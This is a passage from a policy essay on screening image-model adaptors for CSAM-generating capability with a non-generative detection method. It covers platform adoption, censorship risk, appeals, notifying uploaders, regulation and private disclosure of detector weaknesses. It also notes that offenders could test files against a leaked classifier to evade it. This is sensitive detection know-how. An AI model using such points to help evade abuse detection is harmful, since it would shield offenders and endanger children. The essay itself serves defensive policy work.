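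The prototype tests models directly, which is possible here because the test doesn't have to involve a child. It measures what a model can do, so its results apply even if nobody trained the model to undress people. A platform could use a test like this for intimate images of adults and a non-generative test for CSAM. Many tools that undress adults would probably work on pictures of children too, so the test for adult images could also protect children without anyone generating an image of a child.

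No hosting platform appears to have announced since July 2026 that it screens adaptors with a non-generative method. Suriyakumar and colleagues wrote that some organisations might start to deploy their method in partnership with Thorn. Thorn's *2026 mid-year update* (2026) counts 86 companies that use its CSAM detection products but does not mention screening adaptors. A July product announcement from Thorn (2026) describes labels that help moderators decide which flagged images and videos to review first. The lack of an announcement is fairly weak evidence that nobody has adopted the method, because a platform might not want offenders to know that it screens adaptors.

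### Appeals and censorship

Suriyakumar and colleagues raise the censorship objection themselves. Someone has to decide which capabilities a system should flag as unacceptable, and that decision is moral as well as technical. They warn that without clear policies and human oversight, automated filtering "could easily drift towards forms of censorship".

Screening could drift beyond CSAM because the same method works for other content. Someone who replaces the CSAM adaptors in the training set with adaptors of another kind gets a detector for that kind. Suriyakumar and colleagues suggest using the method to correct the labels on adaptors for adult content that their creators marked as suitable for everyone. That would help people who want to avoid adult content, but a platform could just as easily screen for satire of a politician. A stated policy would help if it defined the prohibited category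 narrowly, for instance as adaptors trained on CSAM, and required a public decision before the platform added another.

Human oversight is less effective for flagged adaptors than for most content, because reviewers can't look at an example before deciding whether to overrule the software. They see only a score and some metadata, and may simply agree with the score. Oversight would help more if reviewers saw the expected share of wrong flags next to each score, and if someone regularly checked how often they overruled the test.

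A test is more likely to wrongly flag some lawful adaptors than others. An adaptor for adult art may resemble a CSAM adaptor more closely than one for landscapes does. Drawn characters are hard to judge even when moderators can see the pictures, and Civitai told Thorn that it had struggled to write consistent rules on stylised images of children. A detector trained to recognise children's faces could also flag an adaptor that a parent made from family photographs.

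An uploader who appeals can offer the training pictures, which the platform lacks. The platform could scan them against hash lists, train a fresh adaptor on them with the uploader's settings, and check whether the new adaptor also gets flagged. If the new adaptor is flagged and the pictures are lawful, the original flag was probably a false alarm. If it isn't flagged, the uploader may have supplied the wrong pictures. This would be too expensive to do for every appeal, and some uploaders would have good reasons not to share private photographs. A platform that asks for the pictures must also be ready to receive abuse images.

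Notifying uploaders is harder, because they can't appeal a hold they don't know about, but an offender who learns of a suspicion may destroy evidence. If the platform sent the same neutral message that the file is under review for every kind of hold, neither would learn much from it. The platform could give fuller reasons once the authorised body has decided whether to act.

Regulators must also decide how specific their requirements should be. Kale and colleagues recommend that regulators assess platforms' strategies for preventing the distribution of harmful models. They warn that narrow requirements may quickly become outdated, while broad ones may lead to inconsistent enforcement and vague disclosures. A rule requiring Gaussian probing by name would be too narrow, because the method has only one published CSAM test. A regulator could instead require platforms to publish their false positive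 rates, how many files they hold and remove, and how often they reverse a decision. Common rules across platforms would also help, because an uploader rejected by one site can go to another.

### Publishing how the detector works

If a detector's method is secret, uploaders can't challenge its flags, and platforms can't tell whether the detector they are buying works. Publishing the method also lets outside researchers find faults that the developers missed. The UK AI Security Institute, for example, could rebuild and test Gaussian probing only because the method was public.

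Offenders can read the same papers. Kale and colleagues make a similar point about published descriptions of a model's safeguards, which help careful users find well-protected models and offenders find vulnerable ones. A weakness in a detector may also be harder to fix than a fault in ordinary software. Retraining the detector would probably require CSAM adaptors that show the weakness, and only a few bodies can hold them. Files that passed before the fix would remain in circulation unless the platform rescreened its whole collection.

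Suriyakumar and colleagues have set up a procedure for reporting weaknesses in their method privately. They ask the finder to send three things:

- a description of the weakness, how they found it, its immediate impact and whether they know of a quick fix;
- a working demonstration;
- their plans and timetable for making it public.

The team promises to respond promptly and work with the finder on a fix. It encourages publication once every current user of the method has the fix.

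This is a sensible procedure for a detector in use, but it has no deadline. Software researchers often set one so that a company can't keep a fault quiet by never repairing it. Without a deadline, a weakness with no known fix could stay secret indefinitely while platforms kept relying on the detector's results. The finder also can't check whether every user has the fix, because there is no public list of users. An independent body, such as a hotline, could hold the reports and decide when to warn platforms that the error rates no longer apply, without explaining how to exploit the weakness.

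Platforms could also publish the method and its error rates but keep the trained classifier and its threshold private, because an offender with a copy of the classifier could test a file before uploading it. Secrecy delays evasion but doesn't make the method reliable, so an authorised body would still need to test the classifier regularly on new adaptors.
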